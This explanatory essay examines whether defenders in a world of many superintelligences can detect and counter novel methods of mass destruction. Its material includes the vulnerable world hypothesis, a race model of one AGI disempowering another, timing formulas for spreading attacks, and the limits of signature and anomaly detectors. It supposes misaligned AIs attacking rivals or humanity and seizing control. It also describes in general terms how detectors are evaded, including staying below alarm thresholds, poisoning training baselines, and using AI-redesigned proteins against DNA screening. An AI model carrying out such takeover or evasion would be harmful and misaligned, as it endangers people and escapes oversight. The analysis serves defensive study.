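# Whether defending AI systems can detect and counter novel destructive methods in time

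## What has to hold for a world of many superintelligences to survive

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy. Much of the early writing about such systems assumed that the first one would improve itself faster than its rivals could follow, cripple them, and run the world from then on. This outcome is called a singleton, or a unipolar world. In a multipolar world, several independent actors, such as states, companies, or AI systems with goals of their own, hold comparably powerful AI and none controls the others. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could upset the balance between nations, lists both worlds as stable end points, alongside existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss). A multipolar world is a separate stable end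 point only if it does not lead to that catastrophe.

Some people expect a world of many superintelligences to survive a misaligned one, because no single part could destroy the whole. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) compares this to how human societies contain a fair number of sociopaths and criminals but are not run or wrecked by them, because the rest of the population keeps them in check. A population of mostly aligned AIs (systems whose goals fit human interests) could likewise restrain a rogue one and shut it down. According to the essay, this depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Containment works if defense has the edge or the two sides are about even, but if offense has a large edge, a single misaligned system can do immense damage and perhaps take over.

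Nearly everything depends on that proviso. A coalition with 95 percent of the world's computers and factories will beat a rogue with 5 percent in any contest decided by who has more, but mass destruction need not be that kind of contest. A pathogen that gets loose from one building only has to spread faster than people can stop it, and stopping it takes a particular countermeasure, in the right places, at the right time. So the size of the coalition matters less than the detect-and-counter condition, which has to hold separately for each weapon. Defenders must notice any new method of mass destruction and have a working counter in place before it does irreversible damage.

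### Many powers or one

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a case for a world of many powers in *The Polarity Problem* (2023), a draft paper that mainly models when one AI can knock out another. They suppose that each new artificial general intelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. In a unipolar world, humanity then has a single 10 percent chance that the dominant system is aligned. If there are many such systems, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth will be aligned, so humanity is certain to have some superintelligent advocates. They think the larger population is the better bet. A critical mass of aligned systems might be enough for humanity to survive, and even without one, people might keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do now.

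Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge only tentatively that a world with many superintelligences is safer than a world with one, because the many might fight each other. In a long conflict, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the superintelligences were on its side. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if such conflict is likely enough, a single superintelligence might be safer.

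Their caveat is about long wars, but the same arithmetic implies a quicker danger. If ten systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent, and the chance that at least one is not aligned is almost 100 percent. Adding systems raises both probabilities, and if any one unaligned system can destroy everybody, aligned systems help only to the extent that they can stop it. The chances are probably not independent, though, because developers who copy one another's methods will tend to succeed or fail at alignment together. That makes having many systems somewhat more like having only one.

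Still, it is easier to show that a multipolar world is preferable to a unipolar one than to show that it is safe. If alignment succeeds one time in ten, a multipolar world that people survive one time in three is the better choice. If alignment succeeds nine times in ten, people would have to survive the multipolar world more than nine times in ten for it to be preferable. Much of the disagreement about polarity is disagreement about how hard alignment is.

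*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that competition may push initially aligned systems to drift out of alignment, or let less scrupulous ones displace them, so the number of potential attackers could grow over time. It also notes that in a world of many AIs, makers can learn from a system that turns out badly and do better with the next, whereas a singleton has to come out right the first time. But this advantage only matters if people can survive the errors, which depends on whether defenders can counter what an errant system does.

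### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether one actor could destroy the rest depends partly on which weapons are possible, and nobody knows which are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) through a counterfactual called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of fissile material, which is so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

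In that history, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government can close the physics departments, but someone still works out the method, leaks it, or publishes it on principle. Confiscating the world's metal is hopeless. Extortionists, nihilists, people with a grievance, and people who want to see what happens then destroy cities one at a time. Bostrom argues that any large population contains a few people who would do this. If the fraction is one in a million, a world of eight billion has eight thousand of them.

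Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, most of them white or gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

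- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

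Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true in a world that survives.

The more a single use of a weapon destroys, the harder the weapon can be to make and still count as a black ball. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year of work. If they can make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If they can make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilization probably has a few years left. The second case is more worrying for a world of superintelligences, because one success anywhere could kill billions even if few actors are hostile and the weapon is expensive.

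A multipolar world also keeps much of the default condition, because it has many actors with different goals and no authority above them unless the powers agree to create one. Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades, while the warning before a new weapon is used might be hours or days. A vulnerability can close when someone develops affordable protection, but it can also stay open permanently if no protection is possible, as Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons.

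Bostrom regards the Vulnerable World Hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range.

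Nielsen argues that the planet's survival so far does not rule out a simple arrangement of matter that could wreck it. Random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years, while an adversary who understands the chemistry or physics can go straight to the promising ones. A superintelligence would presumably be good at this kind of directed search. Nielsen also imagines a planet with sands of magnesium grains under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire is practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start a fire that consumes everything in its path.

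The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In a November 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he responded to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper and to a wider belief among technologists that small groups are becoming steadily more dangerous. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality and found that lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear weapon came out about equal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

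Hanson also suspects that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. He suspects this is particularly true when people weigh the extreme scenarios that favor more governance and neglect those that favor less.

The absence of a trend is good evidence against the view that the danger is already visibly rising, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a single discovery. A chart of bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bombings of 1945. Sandberg's observation about support teams also raises a concern about a world of superintelligences. If the need for many skilled people has kept the worst weapons out of small groups' hands, AI systems that can do those people's work remove some of that protection, though small groups would still need materials and equipment.

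### Why deterrence is not enough

Defenders may not need a counter to a weapon if fear of retaliation keeps everyone from using it. The usual precedent is the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces, especially missile submarines, that could survive a first strike and retaliate, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with making the standoff more stable. But deterrence works only if the victims can identify the attacker, the attacker fears retaliation, and the survivors can still strike back at the attacker. In a world of many powers, a novel weapon could remove any of these conditions.

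Deterrence can work when an attack is detected late, but the attack must eventually be detected and traced to the right party. Radar can show where a missile came from, but a disease outbreak or sabotage spread through software may leave no such evidence. The more actors there are with the skill to cause it, the longer the list of suspects, and retaliating against the wrong one could start another war.

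Bostrom holds that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence is inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught, because of an "apocalyptic residual" of actors who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. A misaligned AI might join that residual for reasons that no human shares, for instance if its goal does not depend on its own survival.

Other attackers would care about their own survival but attack anyway, because they expect to survive. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive nearly unscathed, and each side would know that the other knew this, so fear alone could start the war. An attacker who has secretly prepared a defense against its own weapon is in much the same position.

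More actors make all of this worse because, as Bostrom points out, when each has some independent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. If each has a 1 percent chance per year, the chance that at least one acts in a given year is about 2 percent with two actors and 63 percent with a hundred. Destruction could also happen by accident, with no attacker to deter. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one isotope of lithium contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. An experiment with a more dangerous technology could go wrong in the same way.

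### The parts of the condition

Where deterrence fails, defenders have to stop the attack itself. The detect-and-counter condition then breaks down into five requirements, all of which must be met:

1. Defenders notice some trace of the attack or of its preparation.
2. They recognize it as an attack early enough to act.
3. A counter exists, or they can devise one.
4. They deploy it everywhere it is needed before the damage is irreversible.
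5. All of this is true for every method that any attacker might use.

A defense can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. Someone may notice a cluster of odd cases in a hospital's records, but that trace is useless until somebody connects it with an attack. An effective vaccine is a counter, but it isn't fully deployed if it reaches only half the world.

The attack time runs from the start of preparation to irreversible damage, and the hidden period is the part of it before the first observable trace. Detection latency is the time from that trace until a defender recognizes the attack. Counter time runs from recognition until a working countermeasure is in place wherever it is needed. Defenders succeed if the hidden period, detection latency and counter time add up to less than the attack time. For example, if an attack takes 100 days and stays hidden for the first 60, defenders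 who then need 15 days to recognize it and 30 to counter it will finish on day 105, five days too late.

Defenders can fail often even when each step is likely to succeed. If they have a 90 percent chance of success at each of the first four steps, they stop a given method about 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, they stop it 96 percent of the time, but their chance of stopping all of ten separate methods is 67 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic in treating the methods as unrelated, since a good sensor network or a fast vaccine factory helps against several at once. It also leaves out passive defenses, such as filtered air, which protect people whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. A defender's coverage is the share of possible routes against which it has a working defense, and the last requirement in the list is coverage of 100 percent.

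Defenders have some advantages too. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that, with biological weapons, an attacker probably has to work in secret while defenders do not, and that curing a disease may be easier than building and delivering it.

An attack class is a family of attacks that work on the same principle and that the same kind of defense can stop. Most threats that defenders meet are new instances of a class they know, such as another strain of influenza or another piece of malware that exploits a familiar kind of software flaw. Defenders know roughly which traces to look for, and adapting the old counter is often enough. A method is novel, in the sense that matters for the condition, when the defender has neither seen it nor prepared for it. If it opens a new class, the defender has no list of warning signs and no counter, and sometimes lacks the science needed to develop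 them.

Expertise in the old class can even mislead people about a new one. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." He understood chemical bombs very well, and a larger one would have been a new instance of that class. Fission was a new class, plausible only to people who knew physics developed in the previous few decades. A defender's good record against new instances is therefore rather weak evidence about how it will do against a new class.

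## The race between attack time and defense time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively favor a world of many powers, spend most of their draft on when the first advanced AI can disable the next one before it can protect itself. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model concerns AIs that attack each other, and in it, the defender never has to detect anything. Both features limit what the model can show about mass destruction. But it is simple enough to modify, and adding detection changes some of its conclusions.

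### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), both strategic and power-seeking. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and is able to carry out an attack or a defense. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers the other system if that system has not mounted a defense. Four durations settle the outcome:

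- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts, and it is the same for both systems.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and execute an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and execute a defense.

Counting from the day the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can attack at TT + AT. The laggard starts late, so its defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attacker wins if TT + AT is less than LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

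AT < LT + DT.

Suppose takeoff lasts 200 days, the lag is 30 days, an attack takes 40 days and a defense takes 20 days. The attack comes on day 240 and the defense is ready on day 250, so the laggard loses even though defending takes half as long as attacking. If takeoff lasts 400 days, the days become 440 and 450, and the laggard still loses by ten days.

Unlike attack and defense times, the lag does not grow when both systems slow down. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defense each take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 and the defense plus the lag takes 126, so the defender wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting AGIs' access to resources. If both systems instead become twice as fast as in the original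 example, the attack takes 50 and the defense plus the lag takes 76, so the attacker wins. Speeding up both systems equally helps the attacker unless the lag also shrinks, though whether a lag of, say, six months would be fatal is in dispute.

Nobody knows the actual durations, but it is possible to get a lower bound on the attacker's chances just by guessing which durations are longer. The attacker always wins if the defense takes longer than the attack, or if the lag does. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to be months, attack and defense to be days, and defense to take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

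| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | Attacker wins |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | Attacker wins |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | Attacker wins |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | Attacker wins |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends on the exact durations |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact durations |

The probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 0.92, the sum of the first four rows. It could be higher because the attacker may also win in the last two rows, if lag plus defense time exceeds attack time.

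Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the assumption about the lag. In rows that add up to 0.91, the lag is longer than the attack, so no defense is fast enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also try bell-curve distributions for the three durations, and the answer varies greatly with the averages they assume. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defense time of 3, the attacker is practically certain to win. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defense time of 3, the attacker's chance is about 0.3 percent.

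There is a provisional case that the lag and the defense time are each likely to exceed the attack time. In computer security, if an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker can still exploit the flaw it found. The lag could be long if AI abilities improve in unpredictable jumps, though having many competing developers would tend to shorten it.

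No later published version of *The Polarity Problem* has turned up. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists it without a journal, though it names one for another paper by the same two philosophers. The 0.92 is an illustration in a draft that the two circulated for comment, so quoting it as an estimate would be a mistake.

### When the laggard attacks

In a multipolar world, the dangerous system may be one that is behind. Suppose that aligned systems are in the lead and a misaligned one trails them. The laggard can attack at LT + TT + AT, and the leader's defense is ready at TT + DT, so the laggard succeeds if

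AT + LT < DT.

If the attack time is 40 days and the attacker is 30 days behind the leader, a leader that starts on its defense immediately is safe as long as the defense takes less than 70 days. A lead therefore gives a defender as many extra days as it gives an attacker.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the laggard would often try this. It would have no defense if the leader struck first, and they expect the leader to strike because they think a failed attack would leave the leader about as well off as a successful defense. But an aligned leader might refuse to strike first. A laggard that knew this would have much less to fear, and the outcome would then depend on whether the leader could finish its defense in time. So the case they consider unlikely seems to matter most for people who hope aligned systems will restrain a rogue.

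### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple model makes eight explicit assumptions. Letting both systems choose whether to attack or defend changes little, according to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, but some of the other assumptions matter more.

**Attacking is automatic.** In a later version of the model, the leader attacks if p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) is greater than the value of not attacking, where p is its chance of winning. Suppose victory is worth 100, leaving the rival alone is worth 10, and failure is worth 0. The leader then attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −900, it needs a chance above 91 percent. A leader that believed the 0.92 figure would be just above that threshold and would still attack.

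The basic model assumes that there are only two systems and that each knows which is ahead. With more systems, an attacker that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival, so each additional rival adds another condition that has to hold. A system that does not know whether it leads also has to consider that a rival might strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that both changes to the model favor defending over attacking.

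Rival AIs may have different weak points, which would force an attacker to prepare a separate attack on each. This protection probably does not extend to humans facing weapons of mass destruction, because humans share one biology and one atmosphere, and one successful attack can be enough. Extra defenders still help people if they share what they learn, because the attacker then has to act faster than the fastest of them.

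A little experimental evidence also suggests that more players do not always mean more caution. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played games in which they could attack each other. In the baseline games, about half the wars had one attacker, and in the rest both sides attacked at once. In the multipolar games, 51 of the 65 wars had more than one attacker. Part of that increase arises because more players create more chances for two to attack in the same period, and the figures cover only games that ended in war. Letting the models communicate seemed to reduce mutual first strikes, but the behavior of language models in a stylized game is weak evidence about how superintelligences would act.

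A simple race model assumes that whoever finishes first wins for certain. Economists who study conflict often use a contest success function instead, which converts each side's spending into a probability of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest one in which the leader's chance of winning is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and laggard spend on the conflict, and m measures how much an advantage in spending matters. A leader that spends twice as much wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1 and 89 percent of the time if m is 3. The shape of takeoff also matters, because rapid growth can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in computing power.

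Some attacks may also be much harder than the model's definition suggests. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that this might be very difficult even for an early superintelligence, partly because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. However, the ability to retaliate protects a state only from attackers that fear retaliation.

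**The two sides cannot bargain.** War is costly, so rational opponents should usually prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may fight anyway if each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems apply to AGIs. A laggard has no reason to make concessions if the leader can take them and attack later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems are also especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

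Better technology might ease the problem of trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions verifying a system's commitments with interpretability tools, which let people or other AIs examine its internal workings. If that worked, a leader might do better by trading than by attacking, but verification would not help against a rogue nobody knew existed.

**Rivals may act before takeoff ends.** Existing states already have weapons, and they might use them to stop a rival's project. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to this situation and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that some leaders may turn to preventive action if they face an AI-enabled monopoly on power. A longer takeoff gives rivals more time to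 act, so takeoff time no longer cancels out of the comparison between attack time and defense time. IAPS suggests that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, whereas an unexpected jump might not.

The model also has only one round, so a defender that survives it is safe. If new methods keep appearing, defenders have to win repeatedly. A defender with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty years.

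### Starting at the first trace

The most important difference between the model and the detect-and-counter condition is when the defense starts. In the model, the defender begins work as soon as its takeoff ends, whether or not anyone is attacking, and a completed defense stops every later attack. This is a reasonable description of fixing software flaws in advance but a poor fit for novel methods, because the defender does not know what to prepare for. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that computer security heavily influenced their thinking, and that a conflict in which AIs disempower humanity would probably look more like a conventional war.

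Against a novel method, much of the defender's work can only start once there is a trace to work from. The attack time consists of the hidden part and a visible part. The hidden part also counts toward the defenders' total, so it cancels, much as takeoff time did, and defenders succeed if

detection latency + counter time < visible part.

In the earlier example of a 100-day attack, the visible part lasted 40 days and the defenders needed 45 (15 + 30), so they were five days late. They would have been just as late if the attacker had spent ten years preparing in secret.

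Slowing everyone down may therefore no longer help. Suppose a shortage of resources stretches the attack from 100 days to 150 and the counter time from 30 days to 45. If all of the attacker's extra time is hidden, the visible part is still 40 days but the defenders now need 60, so they are 20 days late instead of five. If the hidden and visible parts both grow by half, the visible part lasts 60 days, which is as long as the defenders need. Restricting an attacker's resources helps most when it forces the attacker to do more that others can see.

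Lag also works differently here. Both sides may have finished takeoff long ago, so a late start no longer adds to the defender's time. But a defender with less advanced AI may need longer to recognize an attack and devise a counter, and an attacker with more advanced AI may be able to hide more of its preparation.

What defenders can observe determines when the hidden part of an attack ends. A new sensor can reveal some of what was hidden, and for an attack that spreads, the time this gains can be calculated.

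### Attacks that grow

Consider something that spreads from one target to the next and doubles at a steady rate, such as a disease or a computer worm. Defenders detect it when it has affected a certain share of the population, the detection threshold. The damage becomes irreversible when it reaches a larger share, the damage threshold. Each doubling multiplies the affected share by two, so the number of doublings between the thresholds is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

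time left = doubling time × log₂(damage threshold / detection threshold).

If defenders detect the attack when it has affected 1 in 10,000 targets and the damage threshold is 10 percent, the affected share has to grow a thousandfold to reach the threshold, which takes about ten doublings. With a doubling time of three days, defenders have about 30 days. With the Slammer computer worm's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, they have about 85 seconds.

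| Share affected at detection | Doublings left before 10 percent | Time left at 3 days per doubling | Time left at 8.5 seconds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 | 20 days | 56 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 30 days | 85 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13.3 | 40 days | 113 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 19.9 | 60 days | 169 seconds |
| 1 in 8 billion | 29.6 | 89 days | 251 seconds |

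A sensor that is ten times more sensitive detects the attack only 3.3 doublings earlier, because the attack grows tenfold in that time. Defenders need a sensor a thousand times more sensitive to double the time left from 30 days to 60. The last row shows the limit for a population of eight billion, where the first case is detected. Even then, defenders have only a little over four minutes against the faster attack.

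Slowing the spread gains defenders more time. If a partial measure lengthens the doubling time from three days to six as soon as they detect the attack, the 30 days become 60, the same gain as from the thousandfold better sensor. Defenders can do this without fully understanding the attack, but they need to know roughly how it spreads.

Defenders have to both detect the attack and counter it in the time left. If they take 15 days to agree that they are under attack, they use up five of their ten doublings, and the attack grows 32-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 300. They then have half the time to deploy a counter in many more places.

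Delayed symptoms leave defenders even less time. Suppose infections double every three days, but nobody can recognize a case until 12 days after infection. Infections double four times in those 12 days, so there are 16 infections for every recognizable case. When recognizable cases reach 1 in 10,000, defenders have 18 days left rather than 30. A test that finds infections before symptoms would recover those 12 days, slightly more than defenders would gain by making symptom counts ten times as sensitive.

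Growth in real outbreaks slows as the attack runs out of new targets, but this makes little difference below a 10 percent threshold. In the logistic curve, the standard model of this slowing, it adds less than a fifth of a doubling to the ten. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the attack starts small. An attacker who starts in many places at once skips the early doublings, which removes the extra time a very sensitive detector would have gained. If 1 in 10,000 targets are already affected at the start, even a perfect detector of spread gives no more than the original 30 days.

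### Attacks released everywhere at once

An attacker who starts with 10 percent already affected skips all of the doublings, so the logarithm in the formula is zero. To do this, the attacker has to secretly put the means of attack in place across many locations and then trigger it everywhere at once. A simple example is malicious code that lies dormant in millions of computers until a set date.

If the harm develops slowly, defenders may still have some time to detect the attack after the release, and victims might be treatable for hours or days. But everyone who needs the counter needs it at once, so defenders cannot stop the attack by concentrating on a few early outbreaks. If the harm is immediate, detection after the release is useless, and defenders have to find the attack while the attacker is still putting it in place.

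Finding one hidden copy does not tell defenders how long they have, because the attacker chooses when to trigger the copies. A disease, by contrast, spreads at a rate that depends on its biology and people's behavior. An attacker who notices that defenders have found something may trigger the rest immediately, so defenders have to remove most of the copies before the attacker reacts. If the copies could affect half the population and the damage threshold is 10 percent, defenders have to remove more than 80 percent of the copies.

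But placing so many copies gives defenders many chances to find one. If each copy independently has a 0.1 percent chance of discovery, defenders have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 copies and are almost certain to find at least one of 10,000. An attacker with limited resources may also be unable to place that many copies and may have to rely on something that spreads by itself, which brings back the growth phase.

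But the chances of discovering each copy are probably not independent when the method is novel. If the defenders' instruments cannot detect one copy, they probably cannot detect the others. If there is a 50 percent chance that the instruments cannot detect the method at all, the chance of finding even one copy is at most 50 percent, however many copies the attacker places.

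## How a defender can notice a method it has never seen

A detector identifies attacks by comparing activity with a reference, and that reference largely determines which new methods it can catch. Defenders can look for traces of attacks they already know, for departures from normal activity, for violations of written rules, or for the harm itself. Watching for harm requires the least knowledge of the attack but is the slowest approach. Much of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have worked on automated detection since about 1980.

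### Matching known attacks

A signature is a pattern that a defender expects an attack to leave, such as a string of bytes in a piece of malware. Analysts study a known attack, pick out a pattern that harmless activity rarely contains, and add it to a database. Software then compares each new file or message with the database and raises an alarm if it finds a match. This can catch an attack before the file runs, but only if someone has already seen that attack or a similar one.

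A more general signature catches more variants of an attack but raises more false alarms, and it can still miss attacks that differ too much from known ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) discusses a large test of signature-based detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detectors' success rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors.

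Companies that make DNA to order screen requests in much the same way. Their software compares each order with known "sequences of concern", such as genes for toxins. This works well on known threats. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent a blind test set to the developers of screening tools, every tool found more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025). But *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) points out that the tools can rule out only known sequences and their close variants, so a hazardous sequence that resembles nothing in the database can get through.

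*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could exploit this gap. A protein's function depends largely on its folded shape, and different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. A redesigned protein might therefore still work even though its gene no longer closely resembles the one in the database. The researchers used open-source design software to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. They then worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to run the variants through the companies' screening tools.

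The tools flagged nearly all of the proteins in their original form but could not reliably detect the redesigned ones. One tool missed more than 75 percent of them. The team kept the weakness secret while developers wrote and installed patches. Afterwards, the tools flagged on average 97 percent of the variants most likely to work according to computer predictions.

Both the danger and the repair are a little smaller than these numbers suggest. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025) notes that the work was done entirely on computers, so it is unclear how many of the variants would have worked. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software.

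Most of the same team made the test harder in Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four patched tools held up without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. But the team warned that all four would stop working if AI could design working proteins with little similarity to natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of comparing it with a list of known sequences, could help, but none is ready for use.

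This is about the best outcome a defender can get. The researchers thought of the attack, tried it on their own side's defenses, and closed most of the gap before making it public. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) recommends routine tests of this kind, called red-teaming. But the 76,000 variants were new instances of a known attack class. The team began with 72 proteins already known to be harmful, and the patches work because the variants still resemble them. We can't infer from the 97 percent figure how often the tools would catch a protein that does harm in a way nobody has catalogued.

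### Looking for departures from normal

Anomaly detection can work without a description of the attack. The software first learns from a record of normal activity, such as how much data each computer in an office sends and when. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from this pattern and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In principle, this can catch a novel method at its first unusual step, before it does any damage.

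The defender needs a record, made beforehand, of normal activity that contains no attack. If an intruder was already present, the software will learn the intrusion as normal. Axelsson notes that an attacker could also cause this deliberately, by gradually training the system to accept the attack as normal.

Anomaly detection misses attacks that look ordinary. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen points out that an attacker who knows the detection threshold can design a virus to stay below it. But a virus that infects only a few files a day spreads more slowly, so a threshold can give defenders more time even if it never triggers an alarm.

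The bigger problem is that a great many unusual things happen, and almost none of them are attacks.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose one event in a million is hostile, and a detector flags 99 percent of hostile events and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million events, it will probably catch the hostile one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

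People who hear "99 percent" tend to expect something much better, because they forget how rare the hostile events were to begin with. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are real = (h × s) / (h × s + (1 − h) × f),

where h is the share of events that are hostile, s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of hostile events that it flags), and f is its false-alarm rate. If h is tiny, f has to be about equally tiny before even half of the alarms are real. Sensitivity hardly matters. Raising it from 99 to 100 percent in the example still leaves one real alarm in a thousand, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold makes it one in a hundred.

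Axelsson applied this to a small computer network with a few dozen users. He assumed 100,000 events a day, of which two were intrusions. The results for different false-alarm rates are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector catches every intrusion | Share that are real, if it catches 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
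| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

He thought the network's one security officer would need something like the bottom row. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, he thought most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also mentioned the old advice that intruders should try to get past burglar alarms during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

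In the test results Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. These included all of the anomaly detectors, though he had only one study of them. The best signature-based detectors came close to what he wanted. The systems are old and his base rate was a guess, but the formula holds regardless.

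Attacks with weapons of mass destruction are far rarer than two a day. If 1,000 monitoring stations each decide once a day whether something is wrong, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces about one false alarm a day. If a real attack by a novel method comes once a decade, there will be about 3,650 false alarms for each attack. DNA screening has a similar problem. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience said at a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, Science News reported. Almost every order that the software flags must therefore be innocent.

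The calculation is for a single test, but defenders can follow it with others, as doctors do after a screening test. If they check the roughly 1,000 alarms from the first example with a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about half of the remaining alarms are real. After a third such test, nearly all of them are. AI systems might do this checking cheaply, so it would no longer be limited by one busy security officer's time.

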